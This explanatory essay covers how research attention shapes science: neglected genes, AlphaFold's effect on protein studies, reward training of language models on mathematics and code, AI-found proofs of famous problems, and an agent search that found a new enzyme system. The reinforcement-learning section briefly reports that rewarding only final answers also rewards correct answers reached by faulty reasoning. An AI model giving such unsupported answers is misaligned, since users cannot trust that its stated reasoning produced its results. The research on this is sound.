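Missing structures are part of a wider pattern. Most human genes, which carry the instructions for proteins, receive little research. To find out why, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, trained a model to predict how many papers scientists had published about each gene, using 430 of the gene's physical, chemical and biological features. For genes left out of its training, they compared the model's ranking with the ranking by actual number of papers, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders match exactly.

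The correlation was 0.64 for 12,948 genes, and just 15 features gave almost the same result. They included the gene's length, how abundant its products are in various tissues, and how sensitive it is to mutations. Many of them affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as flies and yeast, raised the correlation to 0.87.

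Early research shaped which genes scientists studied later. The 16 percent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015, and 27 percent of genes had never been the focus of a paper.

Scientists had, to some extent, found the important genes first. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, such as links to human traits, but they received far more attention than that difference would suggest. Funding followed a similar pattern. The model's ranking of genes by money from the US National Institutes of Health had a correlation of 0.70 with the real one, and adding 3,176 features about known links to disease raised it only to 0.73. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody had followed it up until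 shortly before the study.

"Ignored" here means understudied relative to a standard, which is mostly genetic evidence that a gene plays a role in health. A computer can use that standard to list the neglected genes, and Stoeger and colleagues published such a list.

More data would not necessarily have drawn attention to these genes. A later paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that experiments measuring thousands of genes at once often pick out understudied ones, but scientists tend to drop them when they summarize and write up the results. A model trained on the measurements would therefore learn about these genes, whereas one trained on the resulting papers mostly wouldn't.

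### Whether free predictions changed what biologists study

DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million proteins. For a protein with an experimental structure, the prediction added little. For the others it was the first detailed picture anyone had. Hill and Stein used this difference to measure the effect on research. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, counting papers on each but leaving out those that reported structures. Their model was

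expected papers = exp(α + λ*U* + τₜ + κₜ*U*)

where *U* is 1 for a protein without an experimental structure before the release and 0 for one that had it. The term τₜ captures changes in year *t* that affected both groups, and κₜ captures any extra change for the unsolved proteins. An average κ of 0.201, their estimate on one measure, means that research on unsolved proteins grew by e^0.201 − 1, or about 22 percent, relative to the rest.

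Hill and Stein found that papers on unsolved proteins increased relative to papers on solved ones after AlphaFold's release. Across three ways of counting papers, the increase was 16 to 25 percent on average and 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, so AlphaFold is a probable cause. But the solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, and even a 40 percent relative gain for the unsolved proteins would leave the solved ones with roughly 6 to 13 times as many. Hill and Stein found no comparable shift in early drug testing, though that estimate is imprecise.

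One case they describe shows how such a shift can happen. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to learn how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea. AlphaFold helped bring an obscure protein to notice, but the team was using it to answer a question Pauli already had.

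A protein without a structure isn't necessarily neglected, since some famous proteins are just hard to crystallize. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, measured neglect more directly. They classed 6,981 human genes as potentially understudied, using Stoeger and colleagues' model of how much research would be expected on a gene given its features. They then used a language model to identify papers that drew on knowledge of protein structures. The share of these papers that dealt with understudied genes fell until 2021, then levelled off, ending 3.24 percentage points above the level projected from the earlier trend. That gap equals 29 percent of the 2020 share, which is the headline figure, but it reflects the end of a decline more than a surge of new interest.

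Sun and colleagues saw a similar change in laboratory work. The proportion of newly solved structures that belonged to unexplored groups of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2. The change was concentrated among proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions. They acknowledge that laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools appeared in the same period, including models trained on sequences alone.

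Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion about experiments. They compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicted with high confidence, adjusting for earlier differences between them. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, deposits of new structures rose by 41 percent, and repeat work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Structures with new kinds of fold became less common. Experimenters apparently used the predictions to ask more detailed questions about proteins they already knew, such as how those proteins change shape or bind to drugs.

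Hill and Stein's result can be true alongside this one, because a biologist with a good prediction can study what an unsolved protein does without anyone solving its structure in the laboratory. The conflict between Sun and colleagues and Mohnen and Gans is harder to settle, because both measured experimental structures. Sun and colleagues' result depends partly on assuming that a straight-line decline would have continued, so I put more weight on the comparison between proteins. Neither design rules out other causes. The evidence that AlphaFold widened research is stronger for papers about what proteins do than for new experiments on their shapes.

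If Mohnen and Gans are right, the effect could compound, because the experiments that AlphaFold draws towards familiar proteins become training data for later programs. Users of AlphaFold do seem more adventurous than their colleagues. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on it submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures, and more unusual ones. But adventurous researchers may also be quicker to adopt new tools, and the Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind.

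Biologists can also study new proteins without asking new questions. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracked new and revived ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. It argues that AlphaFold produced new concepts mainly within a small computational community, and elsewhere revived ideas that had nearly gone dormant.

### Parasites with too few known relatives

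Chagas disease and leishmaniasis are parasitic diseases that mostly affect poorer countries. BBC News' *DeepMind uses AI to tackle neglected deadly diseases* describes DeepMind's plan to work on both with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. In January 2022, DeepMind also added the proteins of 27 organisms, including the ones that cause leprosy and schistosomiasis, to its database. It chose the organisms in line with the World Health Organization's priorities, according to *Machine Learning Turbocharges Structural Biology* (O'Neill, 2022). People had already identified these diseases as neglected, and they chose to apply AlphaFold to them.

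The program was less reliable for the parasites that cause Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. Wheeler (2021), in *A resource for improved predictions of Trypanosoma and Leishmania protein three-dimensional structure*, traced the problem to the sequence databases, which contained few sequences from the parasites' branch of life. Wheeler gathered openly available sequences from that branch, and the predictions improved significantly. *Context-dependent protein structure prediction analysis and complex stoichiometry inference with MultimerMapper* has since used a modified version of Wheeler's database to study the same group of parasites.

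AlphaFold's low confidence scores had suggested that something was missing. But proteins with no fixed shape also get low scores, so the scores alone couldn't show whether more sequences would help, and it was a parasite researcher who found out.

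## Language models rewarded for correct mathematics and code

AlphaFold could learn only from proteins that somebody had measured. Mathematics and programming don't have this limit, because a computer can check an answer as soon as a model writes it, and the model can try again as often as its developers can afford. Companies have trained language models this way on a large scale since about 2024, and in 2026 AI models settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Unlike AlphaZero, however, these models start from human text, and researchers disagree about how far the rewards take them beyond it.

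### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that come from a check, such as a program's tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version that repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, often eight.
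2. A checker gives each answer a reward, *r*, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's *advantage*, *A*.
4. The procedure adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

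The formula for the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where std(*r*) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push.

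If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about 8 percent of groups of eight include at least one success. If it solves a problem one time in a million, about one group in 125,000 does.

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game of Go because one side wins even when both are played by networks with random weights. A language model that chose its words at random would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Training on text raises the success rate enough for rewards to work, and so it determines where learning from rewards can start.

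Yue and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, because answers unlike the base model's usual ones are mostly nonsense and training discourages them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially sparse when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Unless skills from other subjects carry over, this kind of training has the fewest correct answers to reward on subjects that people have written little about.

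### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

To find out whether rewards teach a model anything new, researchers use a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent but a pass@256 of about 92 percent (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). A high pass@256 shows that the model can produce the solution, even if it seldom does.

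Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. A base model might solve problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. After training, it might solve A in 90 percent of attempts and never solve B. Its average pass@1 would rise from 15.5 to 45 percent, while its average pass@256 would fall from 96 to 50 percent. Researchers call this *sharpening*, as opposed to *expansion*, in which the model learns to solve problems it couldn't before.

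Yue and colleagues found sharpening in almost all their tests. For mathematics, they took base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with versions that other teams had trained on mathematics problems. For code and for problems with pictures, the starting models had already had some tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

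They also ran the training themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed a single 7-billion model:

| Stage of training | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

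MATH500 is an easier and widely used test. On both tests, the gains at one attempt were large and the losses at 256 attempts were small, but the losses grew during training. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2 to 64.3 percent.

On AIME 2024, a contest for American school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

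Training on a stronger model's written solutions, known as distillation, did raise the whole curve. In this comparison, a model gained more new ability from another model's text than from rewards.

The result looks somewhat different when the question is about attention. If a solution appears in one answer out of a hundred, the model can already produce it but rarely does. Training that raises this to ninety makes the solution more salient because it works, whether or not people often wrote about it. AlphaZero's games had a similar effect on the grandmasters, who already knew many of the ideas in them. Training also makes other rare solutions less likely. Yue and colleagues found that it increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

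### Which disagreements are about the measure

Part of the dispute concerns lucky answers. Wen and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, object that pass@k counts correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64 percent of the time.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems the models solved least often. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were five of six and four of six.

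They may have judged the solutions too leniently. They print two base-model solutions as correct. One, for a problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and sweets, adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later subtracts 805 where the method calls for 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right.

Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Reward training doesn't remove the problem either, since rewarding final answers also rewards lucky ones. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning, and concluded that rewarding final answers alone doesn't ensure that the answers depend on it.

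Small tests also make pass@k comparisons harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and it treats this crossover as evidence that training found essentially no new solutions. On a 30-problem test such as AIME, that drop would be one problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) notes that earlier studies lacked a suitable statistical test for crossovers and supplies one. It also argues that a real crossover shows how training has moved probability between problems, not that the base model sets a ceiling.

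An average can also fall when a model learns to solve some new problems but loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore tracked only the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some of them became solvable during training. This is better evidence of expansion than an average, but luck can also produce it. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time, and may then solve it in the next 256. MATH-Beyond, a benchmark made for this dispute, collects problems that small open models fail even with very many attempts, so a trained model can do well on it only by going beyond what its base model can do.

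Models also have to finish within a limit on the length of their answers, which Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, shows to be surprisingly important. Yang compared 20 published models with the models they had started from, on physics and mathematics, and divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing** is answering before the limit.
- **Reliability** is being right more often once finished.
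- **Reach** is solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. Yang then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on the problems where the trained models had gained most under the 4,000 limit. The starting models' score rose from 0.44 to 0.80, above the trained models' 0.68 with 4,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from greater reliability.

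Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. Of the 144 successes on physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5 percent held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. However, these starting models had already learned from long written-out reasoning, which probably left less for rewards to add.

### When rewards do seem to teach something new

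Researchers also disagree about the training itself. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that training for much longer, on problems from many subjects, expands what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists their claim as the main opposing view to Yue's. Yang's 20 models included a later version, ProRL v2. At the length limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within that limit. This is evidence against the claim for physics, but it is little evidence about the wider mix of subjects Liu and colleagues used.

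The clearest case of expansion comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the usual method for solving the hardest problems takes too many steps to fit into the 256 tokens allowed, so a model has to find a shorter one. The base model had practically no chance of producing a full solution even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it succeeded reliably within 16. Chance can't explain a difference that large. However, the researchers designed the task so that they could examine how the solutions worked, and it is much simpler than real mathematics.

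*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that human examples can cause the narrowing. The researchers saw sharpening when they trained an early model to imitate correct solutions and then rewarded it on the same questions. When they skipped the imitation and rewarded the same early model directly, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. They hypothesize that a model only refines solutions it has already seen, but must look for its own if it hasn't seen any.

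The choice of problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concentrated training near the boundary of what the model could do and improved results at large *k* more consistently than the standard method. (Some systems go further and invent their own exercises.)

Yue and colleagues therefore seem mostly right about small open models trained in the usual way. The gain from training can even be quite superficial. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a Qwen3 model's answer with the word "Alright" recovers much of it. But the limit depends partly on the training recipe, since changing the starting point or the choice of problems changes it.

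### Proofs that a computer can check

DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids the problem of lucky answers by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The system started from human proofs, then trained on its own proofs that passed the check, which strengthened it enough to attempt harder statements. In 2024, together with a separate program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest's organizers chose the problems and already had solutions to all of them. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the work in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

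In 2026 AI models began to settle problems to which nobody had a solution. Five of the best known are below.

| Problem | Who posed it | What AI models established |
|---|---|---|
| The most pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart in a plane | Paul Erdős, 1946 | Erdős's conjecture is false (May 2026) |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | Clay Mathematics Institute, as a prize problem, 2000 | Solved (September 2026) |
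| Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | False (October 2026) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True (November 2026) |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Later mathematicians, extending Henri Poincaré's question of 1904 | False (December 2026) |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann conjectured that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, except for a known set at the negative even numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two groups of Lean specialists said they had "full confidence" in it,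 as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Alpöge's announcement, much of which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes in unusual detail who contributed what. The proof builds on a human one, Stepanov's argument for a related statement about function fields, which are number systems made from polynomials. That argument relies on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function is zero at a point. An equivalent for whole numbers is hard to find, because it would require something like differentiating them.

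Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and picked the corresponding setting for the primes. The pair then arrived at chains of *theta lifts*, an existing tool for carrying functions from one symmetrical setting to another, with each link imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the work took about six weeks and that he doesn't yet understand all of it.

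The Poincaré result involved less visible human direction. An "exotic" sphere matches an ordinary sphere continuously, meaning each can be stretched into the other without tearing, but not smoothly. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) traces the problem to 1956, when John Milnor surprised mathematicians by finding exotic spheres in seven dimensions. In 1982 Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the problem in four dimensions, but nobody knew whether an exotic four-dimensional sphere existed.

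In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. The main paper uses an *invariant*, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, and shows that it differs between the new space and the ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof uses a different invariant and establishes a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture that no such spheres exist. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

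Something similar had happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

### What the famous proofs add to the dispute

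These results strongly suggest that models trained on human text can do more than repeat it. It is unclear how much of this is due to rewards, because larger base models, long searches and human guidance could also have contributed.

A checker also makes the distinction between sharpening and expansion less important in practice. If a model finds a proof once in a thousand attempts, Lean can reject the other 999, so the idea behind the proof does not need to be salient to the model. Outside mathematics and code, there is often no such filter. A model asked for neglected social problems might name an excellent one in only one of 256 answers, and a person would have to recognize it among the others.

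Some of the proofs do depart from human patterns of attention. Erdős thought a certain arrangement of points was essentially the best possible, but OpenAI's model found a better one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* mentions the suggestion that Erdős's authority had pointed people in the wrong direction. A mathematician later got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on public sale, to reproduce the result, so an existing model may have been capable of finding the answer before anyone got one to do so. But knowing that a better arrangement existed could have made the second attempt easier.

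The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a similar case. It was so widely believed that hundreds of papers had built on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

The proofs vary in how new their ideas are. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had "toyed with" but never put together. His first impression was that the full Riemann proof was completely different.

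People had already posed the questions behind these five results, however, and fame strongly influenced which ones the companies chose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published a set of ten results, and Willison (2026) quotes its criterion as problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". A problem can meet that standard only if people noticed it long ago. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's system generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. The proofs are therefore outstanding examples of novelty of means. Other programs, unlike the models behind these results, do propose their own conjectures.

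An earlier and smaller result comes closest to being an exception. Anthropic describes how Claude, when asked to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, failed but found a theorem about the zeta function, which the company calls an unintended by-product of the request. Even so, Claude found it while working on one of the most closely studied objects in mathematics, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the theorem to see what was new.

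## Genome models and the 2026 search for unknown enzymes

In mathematics, AI models settled famous problems that people had already posed, but biologists have no such list of problems for most of what living things contain. Sequencing machines read DNA from seawater, soil and other habitats much faster than biologists can study it, and nobody knows what most of the genes in the resulting databases do. A model can learn from these sequences alone, or a language model that has already learned from human text can examine them as a biologist would.

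### Learning from DNA alone

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with several partners in 2025, is one of the largest models of DNA. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, or bases, written A, C, G and T. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the model on about 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). The larger version has 40 billion parameters and can take in a million bases at once.

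Evo 2 is trained like a language model, with the same −log *p* penalty, but it predicts the next base instead of the next token. Giving each base a probability of 1/4 results in a penalty of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). A model can lower this by learning regularities in DNA, many of which come from biology. For example, cells read genes three bases at a time, and in most organisms the triplets TAA and TAG mean "stop". A stop in the middle of a gene usually ruins the gene, so when a triplet there begins with TA, the next base is almost always C or T. A model can learn this without being given any labels for genes, and can then give C and T about half the probability each, which halves the penalty to 0.69.

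Researchers can use the same probabilities to judge a mutation by subtracting the log probability of the original sequence from that of the mutated one. A strongly negative result means the mutated sequence looks unlike those that have tended to survive evolution. Brixi and colleagues found that these scores help separate harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, although Evo 2 was not trained on medical records.

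The developers still made decisions about what the model should attend to. For safety reasons, they left out viruses that infect animals and plants. They weighted early training towards DNA in and around genes, and gave errors on repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight.

### What researchers found inside the models

Brixi and colleagues analyzed Evo 2 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active *features* from a long list. They checked which stretches of DNA activated each feature. Some features matched the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell uses and the parts it cuts out. Others matched spiral sections of proteins, or viral DNA inserted in bacterial chromosomes.

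Evo 2's feature for viral DNA also responded to parts of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. A CRISPR array is a short DNA sequence repeated many times, with *spacers* between the repeats. Many spacers are fragments of viruses from past infections, and RNA copies of them guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. Evo 2 had apparently learned that spacers resemble viral DNA, without labels for either.

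Features that match no known biology are more relevant to salience. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou applied the same technique to ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded to known concepts, such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts. Other features responded consistently to similar sequences but matched no existing annotation. Such a feature might represent undiscovered biology, a quirk of the database, or a family resemblance with no particular function, and the model provides no way to tell which. Its training penalty measures how well it predicts hidden amino acids, not how interesting a pattern is, so someone has to decide which unexplained features to investigate.

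People have made discoveries by sorting sequences with such models and examining the results. Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT had collected proteins too varied for the usual methods of tracing evolutionary relationships. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, the team used a protein language model to divide them into groups, and one group stood apart. Its members' genes contained regularly spaced repeats reminiscent of CRISPR, and researchers who knew CRISPR recognized why the group might matter. They had found a new family of systems, TIGR-Tas, with more than 20,000 different proteins.

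### The species that databases favour

A sequence model has no human prose to inherit attention from, but people chose which organisms to sequence. Ding and Steinhardt showed that this choice affects what protein models learn, in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* (2024). They took versions of the same protein from different species, checked which version a model rated as more probable, and repeated this for many proteins. They then summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If species A has a rating *D* points above species B, the chance that the model prefers A's version of a protein is

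1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A gap of 100 points corresponds to a 64 percent chance that the higher-rated species wins, and a gap of 400 points to 91 percent. Some species beat others regardless of the protein, whereas the ratings would be about equal without a species bias. For instance, the models consistently scored the fruit fly's proteins higher than those of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Much of the bias came from how many sequences the databases held for each species and its relatives.

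Protein designers often treat a high probability from a model as a sign that a protein will work well. Ding and Steinhardt found that accepting the changes a model rates as more probable tends to pull a protein towards the versions found in better-sampled species. An enzyme from a hot-spring microbe can lose its heat tolerance this way. AlphaFold had a related weakness with parasites that had few relatives in its databases. In both cases, the number of sequences from each species reflected human opinions about which species matter, even though the data did not contain those opinions directly.

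### How 950 agents searched for an enzyme

Anthropic tried the other approach and had a language model read DNA. It formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries that start with a scientist noticing something odd. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the group's first result on September 23. Claude learned mostly from text, although the group also trains it in biology.

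*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why the usual searches miss surprises. A standard program starts with the parts of a known system, retrieves similar sequences, and sorts them by a list of features its designers wrote in advance. It misses anything unusual that isn't on the list. Human experts can notice such things, so surveys usually end with an expert reviewing the results, but no expert can review billions of sequences.

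The team chose reverse transcriptases as its test case. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction, and laboratories already use them in many techniques. People set the search up in several other ways too:

- They asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzymes, as Scripps News reports.
- They suggested looking for undescribed partner genes right beside the enzyme's gene, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*.
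- They supplied five known reverse transcriptases to start from, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. It adds that the team did not publish its exact prompts.

About 950 agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.94 billion clusters of similar protein sequences. NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and narrowed those to the 20 most promising.

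The language models used about 210 million tokens in total, roughly one token for every nine clusters, so they can't have read more than a tiny part of the database. They wrote their own software to search it, and that software determined most of what they could detect. A language model can read a sequence without relying on a fixed list of features, but at this scale it needs filters to select which sequences to read.

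### The repeats that one agent noticed

The discovery came from a stretch of DNA that the instructions hadn't mentioned. According to SMARTmania, a supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, a string of As, Cs, Gs and Ts. It called the region "spectacular" because it saw an array of repeats that might resemble CRISPR. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the repeats with known systems and the scientific literature, and wrote a report for people to review.

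Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Each system has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and an array of 3 to 21 regularly spaced repeats. People led the later analyses and laboratory work, which showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. CRISPR arrays do this too, but ART has none of CRISPR's usual protein genes, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 bases long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

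Chip.pl's *Autonomiczne odkrycie w genomie gigantycznych fagów* (2026) stresses that experts normally define what counts as new, whereas here the model set the standard from its own knowledge. This distinguishes it from a program with a fixed list. But much of Claude's knowledge of biology comes from what biologists wrote, and CRISPR has made repeats beside a gene one of the most famous clues in the field. Yoon and colleagues found internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, so the model could detect the repetition itself, but the comparison with CRISPR probably explains why the agent thought it was worth reporting. The sense of what matters that the model inherited from human writing helped here, because it drew attention to a pattern in data that perhaps nobody had read. It would help less with an important pattern that resembles nothing famous.

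### Why ten more searches missed the array

Anthropic's team ran the whole search ten more times. According to SMARTmania, the agents came across the same group of enzymes in nearly every run, but they missed the array all ten times because they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes. The most capable models recognized the array in at least 90 percent of trials when the team gave them the sequence.

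These tests separate two steps that a single success would hide:

P(find) = P(read the DNA) × P(recognize the array, having read it)

The second probability is at least 0.9 for the best models, so the first accounts for nearly all the difficulty. Even if each search had a one in four chance of success, all ten would fail about 6 percent of the time, so ten misses don't mean the chance is tiny. If the chance were one in ten, the team would need 22 searches to have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But the team had no equivalent of a proof checker, and a team that had never seen the array would have had no reason to think the first ten searches had missed anything.

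This is some of the most direct evidence so far about salience in a language model. The agents had the knowledge to recognize the array and access to the DNA that contained it, but they didn't look. The instructions may have contributed, since they directed the agents to partner genes and the array isn't a gene for a protein. Asking the agents to read all the DNA around each promising enzyme might have made the discovery routine, but the people writing that request would have needed to suspect that the DNA was worth reading.

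### Who already knew about the system

Parts of ART were in the literature before Claude's search. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 *Journal of Virology* article on a jumbo phage called MarsHill, which described a reverse transcriptase of this kind and a stretch of DNA beside it that doesn't code for a protein. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the array and the extra protein.

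Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had found these enzymes too. He had come across them in 2022, and they appear in a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor. His team called them "jumbotrons" and, he said, had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published the work, but for the past three years they had regularly used Claude for tasks such as coding and drafting manuscripts, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with it. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records that seem to support his account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems".

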